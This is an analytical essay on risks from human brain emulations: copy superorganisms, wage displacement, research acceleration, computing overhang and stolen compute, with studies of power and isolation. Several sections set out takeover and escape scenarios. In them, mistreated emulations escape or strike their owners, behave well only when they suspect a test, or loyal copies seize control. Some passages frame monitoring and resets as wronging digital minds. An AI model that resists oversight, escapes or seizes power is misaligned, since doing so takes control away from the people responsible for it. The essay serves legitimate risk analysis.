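People's output varies a lot because they get tired, bored and distracted. A superorganism (a group of emulation copies) can reduce this variation by regularly saving an emulation's state and finding the moment when she was working best. Whenever a short task comes up, the group starts a copy from that moment, then deletes it when it finishes and gives its hardware to a fresh one. If the job requires new knowledge, the group saves another state after a copy has learned it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Superorganisms have an advantage here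 because their members would consent to being deleted, whereas an emulation who cared mainly about herself would want to escape.

A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. To ensure loyalty, it could test one saved state exhaustively, then delete each copy made from that state before experience changed the copy's goals.

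Some people already hold views that might allow them to accept being deleted and replaced by a saved copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought you die. Someone who believes she would survive might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country, and each of their copies might too.

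Even a few such people could matter in a competitive market. If wages barely cover hardware rent, a group with slightly higher output can outbid everyone else for the hardware, and emulations who refuse to die would no longer be able to afford what they need to exist.

Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which each of two powers can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary individuals would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose members whom it routinely deletes and replaces anyway. If it could double every three weeks, it would grow back from a tenth of its former size in about ten weeks.

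The example is too favourable to the attacker. Shulman expects the attacker to build new hardware from the spoils of war, but a strike that completely destroys the enemy would leave little to capture. Retaliation on that scale would probably wreck the attacker's chip factories too. Still, a government whose leaders and soldiers don't fear death would be harder to deter.

Shulman also sees advantages. Two governments that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, restrict them to short public messages, and regularly reset them so they couldn't take secrets home. Such teams might enforce a ban on dangerous weapons. He concludes that superorganisms make it more likely that a single power with bad values takes over, but less likely that unrestrained competition destroys what people value.

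Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that evolution and human institutions tend to produce strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams and firms, but much less in nations. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of effort. It is also unclear whether a mind's values are separate enough from the rest of it for anyone to check them like a small file.

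A group that relies on short-lived copies of one central mind would also have trouble learning. If one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent engineer, there may be no easy way to combine their skills in one mind. The group's best all-round mind might be worse at each job than a specialist. And since evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, making them even more loyal might make them somewhat less mentally agile.

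Hanson thinks that contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits of superorganisms more cheaply. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. Such an agreement wouldn't require devotion to a cause. Superorganisms would need property law anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them.

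Hanson agrees with Shulman in part. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, and copies of the same person trust one another more than family members do. He and Shulman disagree mainly about how large a group of copies can stay united. Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that such a superorganism would cover the world, but a much smaller one could still be dangerous. Ten thousand copies with the same loyalties could hold every senior post in an army, and their work might be similar enough to keep them alike.

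Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, extends the argument to any intelligent program that people can copy cheaply, including software not copied from a brain. A program that doesn't object to deletion could accept it without a philosophical theory of survival. If such programs come first, there may never be a market for groups of self-sacrificing emulations.

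### Displacement without malice

Hanson's 1994 essay explains how emulations could ruin people who live by their wages, even if every emulation is kind and law-abiding. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer whom someone offers to copy. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. In symbols, she goes on making copies as long as

w > h + d + m,

where w is the hourly wage, h is the rent of the hardware, d is the repayment on the loan that paid for the copy, and m is the least the copy needs on top to make life worthwhile.

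Each copy an uploaded lawyer makes of herself adds another lawyer to the market, which lowers wages until copying is no longer profitable. A few uploads willing to copy themselves are enough to cause this, provided they can't conspire to keep wages high, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman. Selection then lowers the lowest wage uploads will accept, because those content with less make more copies. Investors would seek out these uploads as the borrowers most likely to repay.

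In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time people have scanned 1,000 workers who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

Early emulations wouldn't threaten anyone's job, because an emulated lawyer who costs $8,000 an hour can't compete with a living one who charges $200. The cost would have to fall 40-fold, which would take about 11 years if computing per dollar doubled every two years. But it might keep falling. If an hour of emulated thought eventually required only 50 cents of computing, Hanson's factor of four would put wages at $2 or less. An emulation could live on that, because computing is most of what it needs. A person has to pay for food and rent, which wouldn't necessarily get cheaper as computing did.

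Hanson advises people to own something other than their ability to work. Total wealth should rise, so someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He suggests taxing uploads and their copies and giving the money to people who would lose out, but concedes that governments have often failed to arrange deals like this. If each copy counts as a person, the tax would also take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, so a billion uploads earning $2 an hour might reasonably vote against it.

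Bostrom points out that a guaranteed income for emulations would quickly go bankrupt if they could reproduce without limit. If the number of copies doubled every week and the economy every three weeks, then after 12 weeks 4,096 times as many copies would share 16 times as much output, so each would have 1/256 as much as before. A guarantee only for biological people would be much more affordable, since they multiply slowly.

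Even people with investments might not be safe. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that very intelligent uploads would find a way to take all the income from biological humans. Humans would then go extinct, he argues, unless the uploads gave them some kind of welfare. Hanson could reply that uploads need property law to protect themselves from one another and would be reluctant to undermine it.

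But in *The Age of Em*, a typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed and the era may last a year or two. The law would therefore have to keep a pensioner's shares valid through what the emulations experience as 1,000 to 2,000 years.

Governments could prevent the fall in wages by restricting copies, though Hanson thinks this would require strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. His model assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which now looks unlikely. If conventional AI takes most jobs first, people will face the same problem without emulations, and emulations that arrive later will have trouble finding work too.

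### Should people let uploaded minds take over?

Baum asks whether it would be so bad if emulations replaced people. He reads Hanson as seeing them as worthy replacements because they would be smarter, more rational and generally more successful. Baum worries mainly that they might not be conscious. Some theories suggest they would be if the parts of the computerised brain interact as those of a real brain do, but the science is far from settled. If those theories are wrong, people might hand the world to machines that can't enjoy it.

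Conscious emulations, too, might find little to enjoy in a highly competitive future. Bostrom describes one in which competition leaves only workers who do repetitive tasks without a break, to keep "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He considers whether play and humour might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, and finds several reasons to doubt it.

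Baum also asks whether emulations would look after the planet better than people do. Their speed might help them deal with climate change or nuclear weapons in time. But Hanson expects them to crowd into a few giant cities, where a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them. Baum finds the balance of risks too unclear to judge, and sees a case for holding back research that would lead to uploading until people understand it better. He adds that the same research improves medicine and helps to find landmines, so its benefits probably outweigh the risks for now. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad had mixed views on a related proposal to ban the creation of any digital minds until 2040, and leaned only slightly in favour.

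In Hanson's model, emulations would take over through separate hiring decisions, such as each law firm choosing the cheaper lawyer, without anyone deciding on the overall outcome. If people want to choose whether this happens, they'll probably have to do so while emulations are still too expensive to replace human workers.

### Resentment and self-defence

People could also give an emulation good reasons to turn against them. An accurate emulation would inherit human instincts to survive and compete. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists, as one of many chains of reasoning about AI risk, the argument that designed AI need not have these instincts, because evolution gave them to living things to help them stay alive. Whatever its merits for other AI, that argument doesn't apply to an emulation.

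Suppose a company confines such an emulation, watches its thoughts, lies to it about whether it is in a test and edits its desires. The emulation eventually works out what has happened, perhaps from gaps in its own notes. It asks for better treatment, and the company resets it again. If it finds out about that too, it may decide that its only hope is to escape or to hurt the company first.

Much of this treatment is standard safety practice. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement, surveillance and changing a mind's goals are likely to wrong an AI that deserves moral consideration. In their story, the company secretly places Emma in virtual situations to see what she'll do. They think developers should resolve the ethical problems before going ahead with such systems. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether safety and the welfare of digital minds conflict. Some worried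 that monitoring and shutdowns could harm digital minds, while others pointed out that a well-aligned mind would need less coercion.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion for practical reasons. Slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled, so he thinks it would be especially unwise to treat uploads as property. He later added, in *The Age of Em*, that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning them, because a free worker would cost little more than her hardware. That wouldn't protect an early emulation, whose owner might spend $350 million a year on hardware and be unwilling to let her quit.

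Owners might try to prevent grudges by resetting an emulation to the same state every morning, so that she never has more than one day of complaints. But if she discovers that she has been reset hundreds of times, she may form a grudge within that day.

Tests can have a similar effect. Hanson imagines emulations agreeing to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. When one unexpectedly gets a chance to steal or rebel, she suspects a test and behaves. But if her owner runs such tests without her consent, she may also suspect a trick when someone sincerely offers to treat her better.

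If one company abused an emulation, she would probably blame that company and might seek help from a court or her relatives. She would become a danger to everyone only if she concluded that people in general would never leave her alone. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the same kind of belief drives both sides to attack. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulated minds is mainly a matter of designing institutions, and that several competing institutions would probably do it better than one central authority. An emulation who could leave a bad host for a better one would have less reason to fight.

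### Ranking the mechanisms

All six mechanisms need a working human emulation. The table lists what else each one needs that nobody has yet shown.

| Mechanism | Further unproven premises | Number | Quality of emulation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty emulation | Testers miss the fault; the fault leaves its planning intact | 2 | Slightly flawed |
| Resentment | Its owner mistreats it; it finds out and wants to retaliate; it gets the means to do great harm | 3 | Accurate, especially in emotion |
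| Seizure of power | Someone can afford many copies; they stay loyal to the plan; they offer something other AI doesn't; rivals fail to stop them | 4 | Skilled and obedient for an owner's coup; accurate if a particular person is to seize power |
| Displacement | Copies become cheaper than people; other AI hasn't taken the jobs; governments allow copying; people without savings get no share | 4 | Good at the job |
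| Value drift | Good editing tools exist; the emulation can use them on itself; nobody reverses the damage; it stops caring about people; it has the means to harm them | 5 | Accurate or flawed at the start |
| Superorganisms | Copies are cheap; some people accept deletion for a cause; large groups stay united; the gains exceed the lost learning; other AI doesn't outcompete them; their aims harm people | 6 | Accurate for an hour or so |

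Another author might divide the premises differently. A mechanism with few premises isn't necessarily the most likely, because some premises are much harder to satisfy than others. It isn't necessarily the most destructive either. One disturbed emulation might kill the patients in a hospital, whereas displacement could leave billions of people without an income.

Better engineering would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. A perfect emulation would have no copying errors that could make it dangerous, but it would have all of the original's pride and fear of death, and so more reason to resent its owner. An emulation with dulled emotions might be safer to mistreat but also more willing to carry out a cruel order.

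Shulman's copies would each run for about an hour, so errors in how their synapses change over days would not have time to affect them. A company could still rent out an emulation by the hour even if it had failed a year-long test.

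## Arguments about the route: partial emulations, spare computing power and stolen computers

All six of these mechanisms start from a working human emulation. Some people worry more about the period before one exists, when half-finished brain research might help companies build dangerous AI that isn't a copy of anyone. The same emulation could also have little effect or come as a great shock, depending on how much computing power is available at the time and how easily thieves can steal that power.

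### The case against emulation research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its author, evidently the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, isn't against emulations themselves. He thinks an emulated human could make itself more intelligent and then stop other AI from killing everyone, and that this would probably be worth the risk. He objects to the research that leads there:

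1. A brain has many parts and processes, some much harder to model than others, so researchers will get some of them working long before they have them all.
2. The early successes will include some of what makes humans intelligent.
3. AI developers will take those pieces and train them to be as capable as possible.
4. The result will be powerful but will lack much of what makes humans decent.

Emulation research therefore does harm unless it succeeds almost completely, and it will more likely stall partway. He roughly estimates that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad.

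A partial emulation is a working model of some of a brain's functions, but not of a whole mind. Benson-Tilsen extends the term to the tools and methods for making one. Even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, presumably because somebody could copy it a billion times and train the resulting network.

The fourth step depends on the temptation to fill gaps in the update rules with machine learning. An emulation built this way might behave just like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually become someone else. Further training would tend to increase its usefulness more than its humanity, because usefulness is much easier to measure.

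Benson-Tilsen thinks the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues leans towards this approach, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Their main example of inferring function from structure is a study showing that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. He points out that strength is only one electrical property and that such a study can't show how a neuron changes over hours or days.

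He considers several ways to avoid creating partial emulations. A secret project could try to complete a human emulation before publishing anything, but it would be large and take many years, and people would leave and ideas would leak. A team could try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would have to build and test small pieces first. Or it could leave out learning, which would produce something like a person who lasts for a minute. He thinks this would be about as useful as a modern language model.

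### What the argument assumes

The third step is believable, since even some supporters of emulation want to use its results elsewhere. Schons, for example, describes brain emulations as tools for studying the computational solutions found in nature, so that people can apply them to other problems.

The second step is harder to test. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience over the decades, but he attributes this to how little progress emulation has made. If that explanation is right, this history isn't much evidence against him.

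One reader of the essay objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brains. The reader argued that if governments let them continue, a few ideas from neuroscience won't make much difference, and if governments stop them, nobody will be able to misuse those ideas. Benson-Tilsen replied that an emulation can rescue people from AI only if it can do something that existing AI can't. A team building one would therefore have given a computer a new ability before finishing the project, and someone else could take that ability. He also thinks a ban on AI would be hard to maintain if emulation researchers kept discovering powerful new methods.

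This reply is effective against plans that rely on an emulation outthinking other AI. It's less effective against the other uses of emulations, because someone might want an emulated person for her values or judgement rather than for an ability that AI lacks. In that case, a half-finished copy of her might be of very little use to AI developers.

The same reader suggested starting with flies and working up through mice to small primates, arguing that an emulated mouse wouldn't become superintelligent however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen answered that a company could enlarge the mouse's cortex many times over and train it, and that if this didn't work with a mouse, it might with a chimpanzee. Nobody knows whether simply enlarging a cortex would be enough to produce superintelligence. Existing fly models can't learn, so they provide no evidence either way.

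A comment under *Digital people could make AI safer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation could lead to fast brain-computer interfaces long before anyone runs a whole brain, and that these interfaces might help with alignment.

### Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI

Bostrom made a related argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from the brain without reproducing any individual's mind, before it produced emulations. He expected neuromorphic AI to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch, because engineers usually have to understand how a system works to design it but may be able to copy features of a brain without understanding them.

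That comparison is weaker now because companies train language models instead of designing them piece by piece, and researchers can explain only parts of how the models work. Neuromorphic AI might still be worse because it would be unfamiliar, and the tests and safeguards that developers have built for language models might not work on it.

Bostrom also pointed out that other AI would still be dangerous when it arrived after emulations. Suppose emulations carry a 10% risk of catastrophe when they arrive, but then help people reduce the later risk from other AI from 30% to 20%. The total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%, only slightly less than the 30% risk without emulations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why help with other AI isn't enough to justify pursuing emulation.

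The gap between the two stages might also be very short. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, raises the hypothesis that something more effective would replace human emulations almost as soon as they existed.

### Why Byrnes wants more brain maps

Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's learning and steering parts came up earlier, took a different view of making connectomes in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He also apparently wrote the longest reply to Benson-Tilsen's essay. He agrees that a project to create a true human emulation would probably do harm, but he thinks brain maps would help alignment much more than they would help AI developers.

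His reason is that the two parts of the brain are so different. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades, and somebody with a small grant has probably already measured whatever a whole-brain map could reveal about a small patch of it. A map is also a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knows but not how it works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so he doesn't think a snapshot would help AI developers much.

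The steering part of the brain consists of a few thousand intertwined groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show researchers where to look first for the groups that produce compassion, but it wouldn't reveal which ones they are.

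Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate every transistor in the hardware of Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time, but almost any computer can easily run a program that reproduces the game's logic.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that his argument isn't mainly about projects that only make connectomes, and he's much less sure about those. He still suspects that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations easier. He and Byrnes disagree more deeply about how much acceleration of AI they would accept in exchange for progress on alignment. Benson-Tilsen would accept almost none. Byrnes says that the amount of alignment progress required should be "high but not infinite", because he doubts that anyone can delay advanced AI forever.

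Byrnes's distinction is more useful than judging all brain research together, but it doesn't show that emulation is safe to pursue. An emulated person has to learn, so a team needs the cortex's update rules as well as a map of the brain, and those rules are what Byrnes would least like AI developers to have.

Timing also limits how much the maps could help. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and researchers would then need years to make sense of it. The connectome wouldn't help with any AI built before then.

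### Would emulation research speed up AI by a day?

The 2026 estimate used earlier for the cost of an emulation also contains a calculation of how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI:

365 days × neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience).

The central case puts neuroscience's share of AI progress at 3% and the $100 million at 7% of a year's relevant spending, which is about $1–2 billion:

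365 × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days.

The low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days. The 7% depends on which neuroscience counts as relevant, but the 3% is much more of a guess. It draws on a list of 20 major ideas in machine learning, of which 2 owed a lot to neuroscience, 5 had a weaker connection and 13 had none. The more recent ideas on the list owe almost nothing to neuroscience.

The high case assumes a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough that speeds up AI by five years, so the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%. It also assumes that the $100 million is a larger share of spending, 10%, so the result is about four days.

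This estimate is reasonable for an ordinary neuroscience grant, but Benson-Tilsen argues that emulation research could have a much larger effect than average because it specifically aims to reproduce what makes humans intelligent. If the $100 million had even a 1% chance of bringing advanced AI five years closer, the expected acceleration would be 18 days.

An emulation programme that came close to success would cost far more than $100 million. At $10 billion, the same formula gives about 77 days. A donor considering a small grant could reasonably ignore the effect on AI, but a government planning a crash programme couldn't.

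### Flourish as a test

Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, is already trying to do what Benson-Tilsen fears. In June 2026 it raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

Flourish mainly advertises lower electricity use. It claims that a graphics card in a server uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. To find out how, it is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, structures of neurons that may play a key role in processing information. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting to discover the brain's core algorithm.

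Flourish shows that AI investors will pay a lot for what the brain might teach them, which supports the third step of his argument. It doesn't yet support the second step, that researchers can extract useful parts of the brain before they understand the whole. It also doesn't show that emulation projects would supply those parts, because Flourish is funding its own research and, with five times the $100 million in the estimate, might find them first.

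Benson-Tilsen accepts that his conclusion would change if Flourish or another group had worked out the dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project could then add little further danger, and it might make sense to race to finish a human emulation. Until then, he thinks one harmful project doesn't justify another.

Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it plans to offer a continuously learning model for consumer devices. If that model learns well because of something the company measured in real synapses, the worry about partial emulations will become much more serious. If it is ordinary machine learning marketed as brain-inspired, we will learn very little from it.

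### Computing overhang

Even if nobody misuses the research, the risk from a human emulation could depend on when it arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in 2014 that an earlier arrival would probably be safer, because slower computers would make the emulation's effects more gradual.

The danger of waiting is a computing overhang, which is spare computing power that lets a new kind of mind run in great numbers, or very fast, as soon as someone invents it. Suppose a company can spend $350 million a year, enough to run one emulation at today's estimated cost, and computing and memory per dollar double every two years.

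| Years from now | Emulations the same budget can run | Cost per hour of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $40,000 |
| 10 | 32 | $1,250 |
| 20 | 1,024 | $39 |

If the company starts its first emulation now, everyone has years to get used to emulations before they become cheaper than a $200-an-hour expert. If finding the last missing update rule takes another 20 years, the company can start 1,024 emulations on the same day, each already cheaper than the expert. Governments then have to deal with a thousand emulations without having had time to see what one does, even though the emulation itself is the same in both cases.

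Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* measures the overhang as the number of emulations a million dollars could run when emulation first becomes possible. In each of its 100,000 simulated futures, emulation requires sufficient hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware arrives last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of data on computer prices, neuroscience arrives last in 51% and hardware in 32%.

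If hardware is the last technology to be ready, there is no overhang. The project has between $1 million and $1 billion to spend and can only just afford one emulation, so $1 million buys at most one. If neuroscience or scanning is last, $1 million typically buys fewer than 1,000 emulations but can buy billions. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible the most extreme cases are, and his model relies on his own guesses about how fast each field will progress.

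He also expected the order to affect how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals while waiting for computers powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years in which the field seemed to make no progress.

As of 2026, hardware is no longer the main obstacle. A large data centre can hold the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs in the central estimate, but nobody has a scan of a human brain or the update rules. The forecast used earlier puts the world's AI computing at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later, enough for 2,000 and then 5,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. The later the first emulation arrives, the more copies could run as soon as it works.

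So Eckersley and Sandberg's reason for wanting emulation early still makes sense, but the period when slow computers would have held it back is ending. The obvious way to get emulation sooner would be a crash programme to find the update rules, which is the research Benson-Tilsen most wants to prevent.

The jump may be less dramatic than these totals suggest. AI companies already use the chips and would have to turn off profitable systems to free them. More chips would mainly let more copies run, rather than make each copy much faster. A first human scan would also be hard to hide, because observers might notice an order for 16,000 microscopes even if they missed a breakthrough in the update rules.

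### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg's more tentative suggestion, to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, would affect who the first emulations were. Suppose there is enough computing power to run 50 emulations when the update rules become available. If only one scan exists by then, all 50 will be copies of one person. They can be 50 different people if 50 scans are ready, and different people are less likely to share a plan or a hidden flaw. In Sandberg's model, a few brains may likewise become the templates for many emulations if scanning is the last technology to arrive.

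But a stock of scans would also make the overhang worse. With the scans and chips already in place, only the update rules would be missing, and once researchers worked those out, dozens of emulated people could start running in data centres at once. Scanning first therefore makes the emulated population more varied but its arrival more sudden.

At current prices, nobody is likely to build up such a stock of brain scans. One set of microscopes would cost about $4 billion and take a year to scan each brain. Scanning 50 brains would therefore take 50 years with one set, or one year with 50 sets costing $200 billion. Preserving brains without scanning them is much cheaper, but each set of microscopes would still have to scan them one at a time later.

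### Stolen computers and stolen copies

Eckersley and Sandberg also link the risks to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily steal computing time. One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a science-fiction forum discussion.

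Property rights matter so much because theft could let early emulations multiply quickly without any change in their minds. An early emulation couldn't earn its own running costs, let alone pay for a copy. But if each emulation could steal 20,000 chips a month and start a copy on them, 50 emulations would become 100 after a month. In less than seven months, they would fill all 100 million of the chips forecast for the end of 2027. In practice, owners would notice and start unplugging machines.

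Countries would have similar incentives. A government that expected a rival to take over its data centres might attack the rival's data centres first, or use its own emulations for military purposes before testing them.

With current hardware, a thief couldn't run an early emulation on thousands of hacked home computers. The emulation's parts must exchange signals up to 10,000 times a second, and a message across an ocean takes tens of milliseconds, so the emulation would miss hundreds of updates before the message arrived. The thief would need most of a data centre, whose owner would probably notice. If engineers learned to run a mind on 15 chips, a theft could be small enough to miss.

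A thief might also copy the emulation and run it elsewhere. At 2 petabytes, a full copy would take about 44 hours to send over a 100-gigabit connection, or half a year over a 1-gigabit one. It would also fit on a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives, so an employee who could physically remove them might be a greater threat than a hacker. A thief could question the stolen copy about its owner's security and reset it whenever it refused to answer.

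Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how many attacks they face. Suppose an attacker must get through k independent layers of defence, has a probability p of getting past each one, and makes n attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p^k)^n.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each of four layers of defence, 1,000 attempts give about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. If AI lets the attacker make 100,000 attempts, success is almost certain. Two more layers bring the chance back down to about 10%. Real defences often share weaknesses, though, and a good attacker learns from failure, so extra layers may help less than this.

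Another concern in the forum discussion is that if other AI arrives well before emulation, it may find hacking or enslaving an emulated human relatively easy. Emulation now looks likely to come second, so its owners might have to defend it against AI systems more capable than the emulated person. They could also use AI for that defense, and nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

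### Open or closed research

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether computers can be secured. Publishing emulation technology should make it safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They cautiously lean towards thinking that owners can secure their computers, so they suggest open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

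Open code could let several groups run emulations, so that no one government or company had a monopoly, and it would let outsiders look for faults. Closed code would make it easier for a company to hide problems with an emulation, or how the company treats it. But if computing power is easy to steal, open code gives thieves a working program to run on it.

At first, open code would mostly help governments and large companies, because a student or a small group couldn't afford the 20,000 chips needed to run a human emulation. That would still give some protection against a monopoly, but much less than people usually expect from openness.

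Benson-Tilsen worries about those same companies, which could legally take a published learning rule and use it to train an AI unrelated to the person the rule came from. Open research therefore reduces the risk that one group controls all the emulations, but increases the risk that someone builds other AI from their parts. A laboratory could publish its tests and its map of the steering circuits but keep the cortex's update rules private, though outsiders could not then check the part most likely to change who an emulated person becomes.

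## Studies of people: power, isolation and altered brains

An accurate human emulation would start with a human mind, so studies of people are the most direct evidence about how it might react to authority, confinement or small copying errors. But no person has been copied, edited or run at five times normal speed, so these studies can show where trouble might start but provide much less evidence about how far it would go.

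### Does power corrupt?

It's hard to learn whether power corrupts by watching politicians and executives, since corrupt people may be more eager to get those jobs. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by giving people power in experiments with real money.

For the first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room. In the simplest version, the default gave the leader 220 points and a single follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option, which was to take 150 extra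 points at a cost of 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader took extra money:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| **Three options** | 39% | 61% |
| **Four options** | 59% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to take extra money as those with the least, but power may not explain all of the difference. Followers lost 60 points in total however many there were, so a leader with three followers took only 20 from each, which may have felt less cruel than taking 60 from one person. The fourth option also offered three times as much money, which might have tempted anyone.

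The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, everyone said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose taking extra money, and the researchers told the participants this. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after another five the same leaders gained the option of taking 150 points. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed taking extra money, 81% of those with added power took it at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53% of those without. Most of the increase came once the bigger prize was available. The increase from more followers alone was not quite statistically significant.

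Bendahan and colleagues had also given the students a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but the team found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of power. An emulation of someone with a long record of honesty would probably behave better at first, but might still get worse with power.

The team measured testosterone in saliva before the experiment, and the effect of power was more than twice as strong in leaders with high levels as in those with low levels. The team didn't change anyone's hormone levels, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the result. If testosterone itself is responsible, an emulation's behaviour in a powerful job could depend on how accurately its builders modelled that one chemical.

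The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment on how power corrupts people. The researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best score for leadership, but told only half that they would be the boss in a group task and control the rewards. The researchers concluded that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic. An emulated adviser whom ministers constantly praise might be at similar risk, though a few minutes of power in a laboratory task can't show the effects of ten years in a ministry.

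### Does power reveal character?

An alternative view is that power mostly reveals the character someone already had. Power frees people from having to do what others expect, so differences in their characters become more visible. Bendahan and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that fit this view. In one, power made people who cared little about being moral more self-interested. In the other, it had the same effect on people who treated relationships as exchanges of favours.

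If power mainly reveals character, researchers could give a candidate for emulation real authority while she was still alive and expect her emulation to use it much as she did. If power changes people, a good result in that trial would become less informative the longer the emulation stayed in charge. The Swiss results partly support both views, since the effect varied with testosterone but also appeared in honest people.

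Much of the older evidence on power is weak because, in many experiments, psychologists only asked people to imagine or remember having it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that this may not resemble real power and participants may guess what the researcher expects. Their own experiments are better in this respect, but the leaders were all students, mostly around 21, and those in the second experiment earned about $59 on average.

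The students also knew that nobody would find out who had taken the money. An emulation would have much less privacy, because its owner could record every decision it made and the simulated brain activity behind each one. That might keep the emulation honest for as long as somebody else controlled the records.

### Isolation

The first emulation might live in a simulated room and talk only to a few engineers. The closest thing to a controlled experiment on such isolation is Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars in which six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tested the men's mood, stress and alertness every week, asked them about conflicts, and recorded their sleep with wrist monitors.

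On average, the crew hardly changed. Their depression scores doubled in the second half of the mission, but only from about 1.5 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The differences between the men were much larger. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and mild to moderate symptoms in more than a tenth. Another had persistent insomnia, was often tired, and had frequent lapses of attention. Two others drifted away from a normal daily rhythm of sleeping and waking. The remaining two showed no disturbance or distress in 17 months.

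The men reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. The two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85% of all the conflicts. An emulation's owner would be in a position like mission control's, but would have far more power over the emulation than the organisers had over the crew. The owner could pause it in the middle of an argument or delete its memory of the argument.

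Mars-500 was also much gentler than an emulation's life might be. The men were healthy volunteers whom space agencies had selected and trained. They had company and a known end date, and were free to quit. Six men are too few to estimate how often breakdowns would occur in a larger group. The researchers had removed a question about suicidal thoughts from the depression questionnaire because of cultural sensitivities, so the scores might miss the most serious sign of distress.

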